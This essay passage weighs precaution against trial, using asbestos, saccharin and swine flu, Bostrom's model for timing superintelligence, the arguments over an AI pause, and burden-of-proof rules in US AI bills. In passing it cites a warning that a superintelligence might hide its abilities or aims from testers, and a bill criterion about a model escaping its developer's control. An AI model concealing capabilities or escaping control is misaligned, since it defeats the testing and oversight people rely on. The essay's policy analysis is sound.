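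Some things can also be learned only by trying, which is part of Wildavsky's case for resilience. If the owners need to know whether the plant can survive beside a quarry, they might dig a small pit at one end of the valley and watch the plant. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports such a trial as long as it leaves the rest of the valley intact.

### Late lessons and false alarms

Defenders of precaution also appeal to history. The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, in 2001 and 2013. In the 2013 volume's chapter *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner note that most of the cases in the two volumes are misses, or "false negatives".

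Asbestos is the best-known example of a hazard that was banned long after the first warnings. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type in general use until 1999. The first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with one cancer was plausible but unproven, would have spared the Netherlands 34,000 victims and €19 billion compared with the actual ban in 1993.

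Acting on warnings can be justified even when few of them are right, if the possible loss is large enough. If heeding a warning costs €200 million and would save €19 billion when the warning is right, acting pays if more than about 1 in 95 such warnings is right, without counting the lives saved. But asbestos was one of the worst cases of the century, so someone reading a new warning about a chemical can't assume the loss would be as large.

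The case studies can't show the base rate because the editors chose them for their lessons, and that selection leaves out most of the ignored warnings that came to nothing.

In a second study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody had accused regulators of acting against a danger that was minor or did not exist. They found 88 such accusations and judged that only four were correct. The four concerned a disease of American maize, the 1976 swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, and the safety of eating irradiated food.

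This is good evidence that critics of regulation often use bad examples, but it doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Four of the 88 accusations held up, and nobody knows how many mistaken precautions never attracted an accusation. To find the rate of false alarms, researchers would need to list every precaution regulators took in some period and follow up each one, whether or not anyone had complained.

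The way the team sorted the cases also kept the number of false alarms down. They reasonably did not count a case as a false alarm if scientists were still arguing about the danger, but some of the 84 may therefore turn out to be false alarms. They also put risk-risk trade-offs in a separate category, so a regulator who acts against a real but small danger and creates a larger one has not raised a false alarm by their definition, even though the action does more harm than good.

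False alarms are also harder to discover than misses. A miss such as asbestos leaves patients with a recognisable disease, but if regulators ban a harmless chemical, people stop using it and few scientists will spend years proving that it was safe. The false alarm over saccharin was discovered partly because people kept using it. After tests in 1977 linked saccharin to cancer in rats, American officials proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label. Scientists went on studying saccharin and found that it caused the tumours in a way that does not apply to humans. Congress dropped the label in 2000.

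A false alarm can cause harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccine caused about 450 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse, or roughly one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The officials who ordered the vaccinations were not necessarily wrong, since they feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

Misses can also stay hidden. If a common chemical causes a few extra heart attacks in every city, doctors may never trace them to it. The historical record therefore can't show which error is more common. But it does show that waiting for proof can lead to a great many deaths when a disease takes decades to appear, and that is enough to support the Rio version of the principle.

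### When to prevent and when to try

Whether people should prevent a danger or learn about it by trial depends on several things they can often find out in advance, even when they can't estimate the probability of harm.

| Question | Favours prevention | Favours trial |
|---|---|---|
| Can the victims recover? | No, or only after generations | Yes, with repair or treatment |
| How far would one failure spread? | Through a whole population or system | No further than the place where it started |
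| How soon would harm show? | Decades later | Within days or months |
| What do people give up by waiting? | Little, because they have a good substitute | Something they urgently need |
| How can they learn more? | By studying the danger safely | Only by using the thing |
| Could the precaution do comparable harm? | No | Yes |

The reasons for and against heavy caution often conflict in a single case. Asbestos and thalidomide both called for prevention, but for different reasons. Asbestos did not threaten humanity, and its harm did not spread from person to person, but the cancers typically appeared 30 or 40 years after exposure. If an industry takes on 10,000 new workers a year and the first deaths come after 30 years, it has exposed 300,000 people before it learns of the danger, so a staged release would not have helped. Thalidomide harmed children within months, so doctors could learn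 from it much faster, but the injuries were permanent and the drug's only benefit was as another sedative.

When a danger could be catastrophic and the answers mostly favour prevention, uncertainty about its probability is a weak reason not to act. Sunstein now agrees, and in the 2024 essay he calls strong protective measures reasonable when nobody knows the probability of a genuine catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He accepts that people may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

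He also explains why a society can't take that attitude toward every conceivable catastrophe. If it faced 10, 20 or 1,000 such hazards and paid heavily to eliminate one after another, it could run out of money while other dangers with a 90% chance of happening went unaddressed. If each precaution cost 1% of national income, a country might afford five but not 100.

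## Should advanced AI be delayed until it is safer?

A society that can afford only a few very expensive precautions has to decide which risks justify them, and people disagree sharply about whether advanced AI is one. Supporters of delay say that AI developers are risking everyone's lives. Opponents reply that delay also kills people, because AI might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill most people now alive.

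The argument is mainly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every kind of thinking. Nobody has launched one yet, so there are no past accidents or cures to count, and the estimates come from models and personal judgement.

### Risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

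His first calculation gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and would live another 1,400 years on average. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* has to be below about 97%. Most of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to 33%.

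Developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's timing model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, and research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%. But four in five of the people who die that year, about 2% of the population, would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait in the model is only eight months.

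Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the risk at which people should stop waiting and launch:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed of safety research. If research removes a share *g* of the risk each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*).

| Risk removed each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
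|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, launching early is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, while a year of very slow research saves fewer people than die in the meantime. The best wait is longest when the speed of research is somewhere in between. However, if the risk is 99% and research makes no progress, it is best never to launch.

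Bostrom then changed the model in three steps, first giving less weight to distant years, then making life after the launch twice as good, and finally making people less willing to gamble with their lives. For a starting risk of 50% and research that halves the risk every year, the best wait is between three and four years in all four versions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. But if research removes only 1% of the risk a year, the best choice is to launch at once in the original model, wait 29 years after the first change, launch at once after the second, and wait 4.4 years after the third. Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn his basic result. That is true if safety research is productive, but if it is slow, the best wait depends heavily on assumptions about what people value.

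He also expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could release, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research removes 5% of it a year. Once the system exists, research removes about 30% of the remaining risk in four months and another 25% over the next year. If developers could skip the five years, the best choice in the model would be to do so, pause for 16 months and launch with a risk of about 26%, even though going through the five years first would lower the risk to about 20%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on rates of progress that he assumed rather than measured.

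### What the 97% leaves out

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a 2003 paper, he also counted future generations and found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years on average, far more than any delay anyone has proposed.

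Many readers objected that the model left out future people, since people alive today care about what happens after their deaths. One reader reran it assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, this assumption would lengthen the wait from eight months to almost 11 years and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

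Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. By the first formula, it would then be better to kill 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, because 4% of 1,400 is 56 years, which is more than 40. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people must care about more than average life expectancy.

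Others pointed out that medicine may improve without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. Some readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using AI to dominate everyone else. The model doesn't include these outcomes.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, adds that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He thinks that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. Bostrom told his critics that he does not endorse the perspective behind his calculation as the whole of ethics, but thinks its implications are worth working out. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison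 with surgery is still misleading, because a patient who chooses heart surgery doesn't put everyone else's life at risk.

The timing model also overstates the death rate. If 170,000 people die every day, about 62 million die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but the model uses 2.5%. Both rates are compatible with people living 40 more years on average, because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, while in reality most people die old. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait would become roughly ten years, even without giving any weight to future generations.

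### The case for waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. In Bostrom's account of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they regard disaster as almost certain and propose a treaty with no end date, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

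Bostrom's own model would support a long delay if he accepted their estimate of the risk. At a 99% risk, the best delay in the model is 16 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 58 years if it removes a thousandth. The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast safety research can go, and less about whether delay does harm.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed a less drastic plan in *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies would share everything about their models except the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that outsiders could check their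 work.

The group does not want to stop progress. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor. Under the plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

At the present death rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay. Suppose superintelligence would have saved them all, and launching it in 2030 would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. The delay would then raise life expectancy if it lowered the risk to about 14% or less. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, 22% of people would die while waiting, and the delay would not raise life expectancy even if it removed the risk entirely.

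People who favour delay also disagree about when a pause should start. Some argue for an early pause because nobody knows in advance which system will be the first dangerous one. Starting a year too early would let about 0.8% of people die, assuming superintelligence would have saved them. If waiting that year carried even a 1% chance of stopping too late, and stopping too late would kill everyone, the early pause would lead to fewer expected deaths. Bostrom answers that an early pause improves safety less, because researchers don't yet have the system they need to study. People might also decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

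### Can Yudkowsky hold both views?

In 2007 Yudkowsky argued that acting on every serious-looking warning would demand too much, but he now wants one of the most demanding precautions anyone has proposed.

The two positions are consistent if he is right about the risk. If disaster is almost certain, a ban passes the usual cost-benefit test, without any special rule for irreversible harm, as long as it does less harm than the loss of everyone's lives.

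Irreversibility matters more to someone who puts the risk at, say, 10%, because nobody could learn from an error that killed everyone. The argument about hindsight then supports a ban, because if no budget can prevent every mistake in a complicated project, and one mistake would be final, the only safe course may be not to start.

But Yudkowsky's question to his critics, about which other 50 things people were worried about, also applies to him. If the evidence for a worldwide ban were as strong for many other dangers, the world could not sustain all those bans, so someone who proposes this one has to show that few other dangers are as likely and as final. Yudkowsky's near certainty would be enough to set superintelligence apart, but many people who take the risk seriously don't share it, and there is no record of past launches to check it against.

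It is also uncertain whether people could recover from the first serious error. If AI improves gradually and its failures start small, developers can learn from them, as they do from a staged release. Haggstrom warns that a superintelligence might hide its abilities or aims from its testers. Early trials could then all go well but provide little evidence of what would happen later.

### How a pause could do harm

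Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries, or from companies to the military if the rules exempted national security. Governments might build a surveillance system to enforce the pause and keep it after the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent by default, because there would be a reason to extend it a little each time it was due to end.

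One of the bigger worries about a pause is that chips and algorithms could keep improving while the most advanced AI stands still. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the first model after a six-year pause could use eight times as much computing power as the last model before it, for the same money. People would have had no chance to learn from models in between.

One reader replied that many of these harms would come from a pause that failed, such as one that some countries ignored, and that a proper pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms. The reply is partly right, but a fair estimate has to include the chance that an actual pause would fail in such ways. The same standard applies to Bostrom's strategy of hurrying first and pausing at the end, which requires developers to stop when the system is ready and pressure from rivals is probably strongest.

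Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is one in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra care, since that needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says any current lead is only a few months, so such a pause would be short. A longer one would need a government or a treaty, which brings in more of the dangers on his list. He assigns no probabilities to the 14 dangers, so the list can't settle whether a pause would do more harm than good.

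### Who has to prove what?

Lawmakers regulating AI also have to choose between the two kinds of error, partly by deciding who has to prove what. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, models of uncertain safety go on sale, and the more likely error is a miss, where a dangerous model is released. Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe keeps those uncertain models off the market, so the more likely error is a false alarm, where a safe model is blocked.

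Suppose delaying a model for six months would cost $2 billion and let its developer remove a danger that could cause $100 billion of damage. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 2%. If a court will block the model only when disaster is more likely than not, every model with a risk between 2% and 50% will go on sale. If the developer instead has to show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, it will need about 30,000 trials without a disaster, and the public will wait for many models that are safe enough.

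In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had been circulating in Congress. The bill puts the burden on the government to justify blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department could block a model only by making its case to a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

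A high bar protects developers and their customers from a government that blocks models on a hunch or for political reasons. But the word "imminent" could exclude much of what people fear. If a model had a 5% chance of helping someone make a bioweapon within two years, the expected harm could be enormous, yet a court might well find that the danger wasn't imminent.

The government would also depend on others for its evidence. Under the draft, independent evaluators would check the models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. According to Stanciuc, the journalist Shakeel Hashim objected that the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An evaluator that finds too many problems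 may not be hired again, even if its current fee does not depend on what it finds.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite one part of the bill, the wording that would override some state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

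Hashim and other critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as requiring independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Three of the bill's four definitions of a serious safety incident don't require anyone to have suffered harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but officials could still act only on large events. Either text may take a long time to become law. In mid-September, Saxena noted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

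State laws mostly don't specify who must prove what before a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that they centre on making developers adopt and publish safety plans. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it praised the law for using disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". Published plans help outsiders spot a danger, but they don't determine what happens after someone finds one.

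A law could put the whole burden of proof on developers by allowing release only after a system meets safety standards. Bostrom thinks such a rule might be better in theory than a ban, but that it would be hard to write the standards precisely enough. A law could also divide the burden. The government would have to show only that a model had failed a test that everyone had agreed on beforehand, and the developer would then have to explain the failure before releasing the model. Feynman wanted NASA to treat its damaged O-rings in much the same way.
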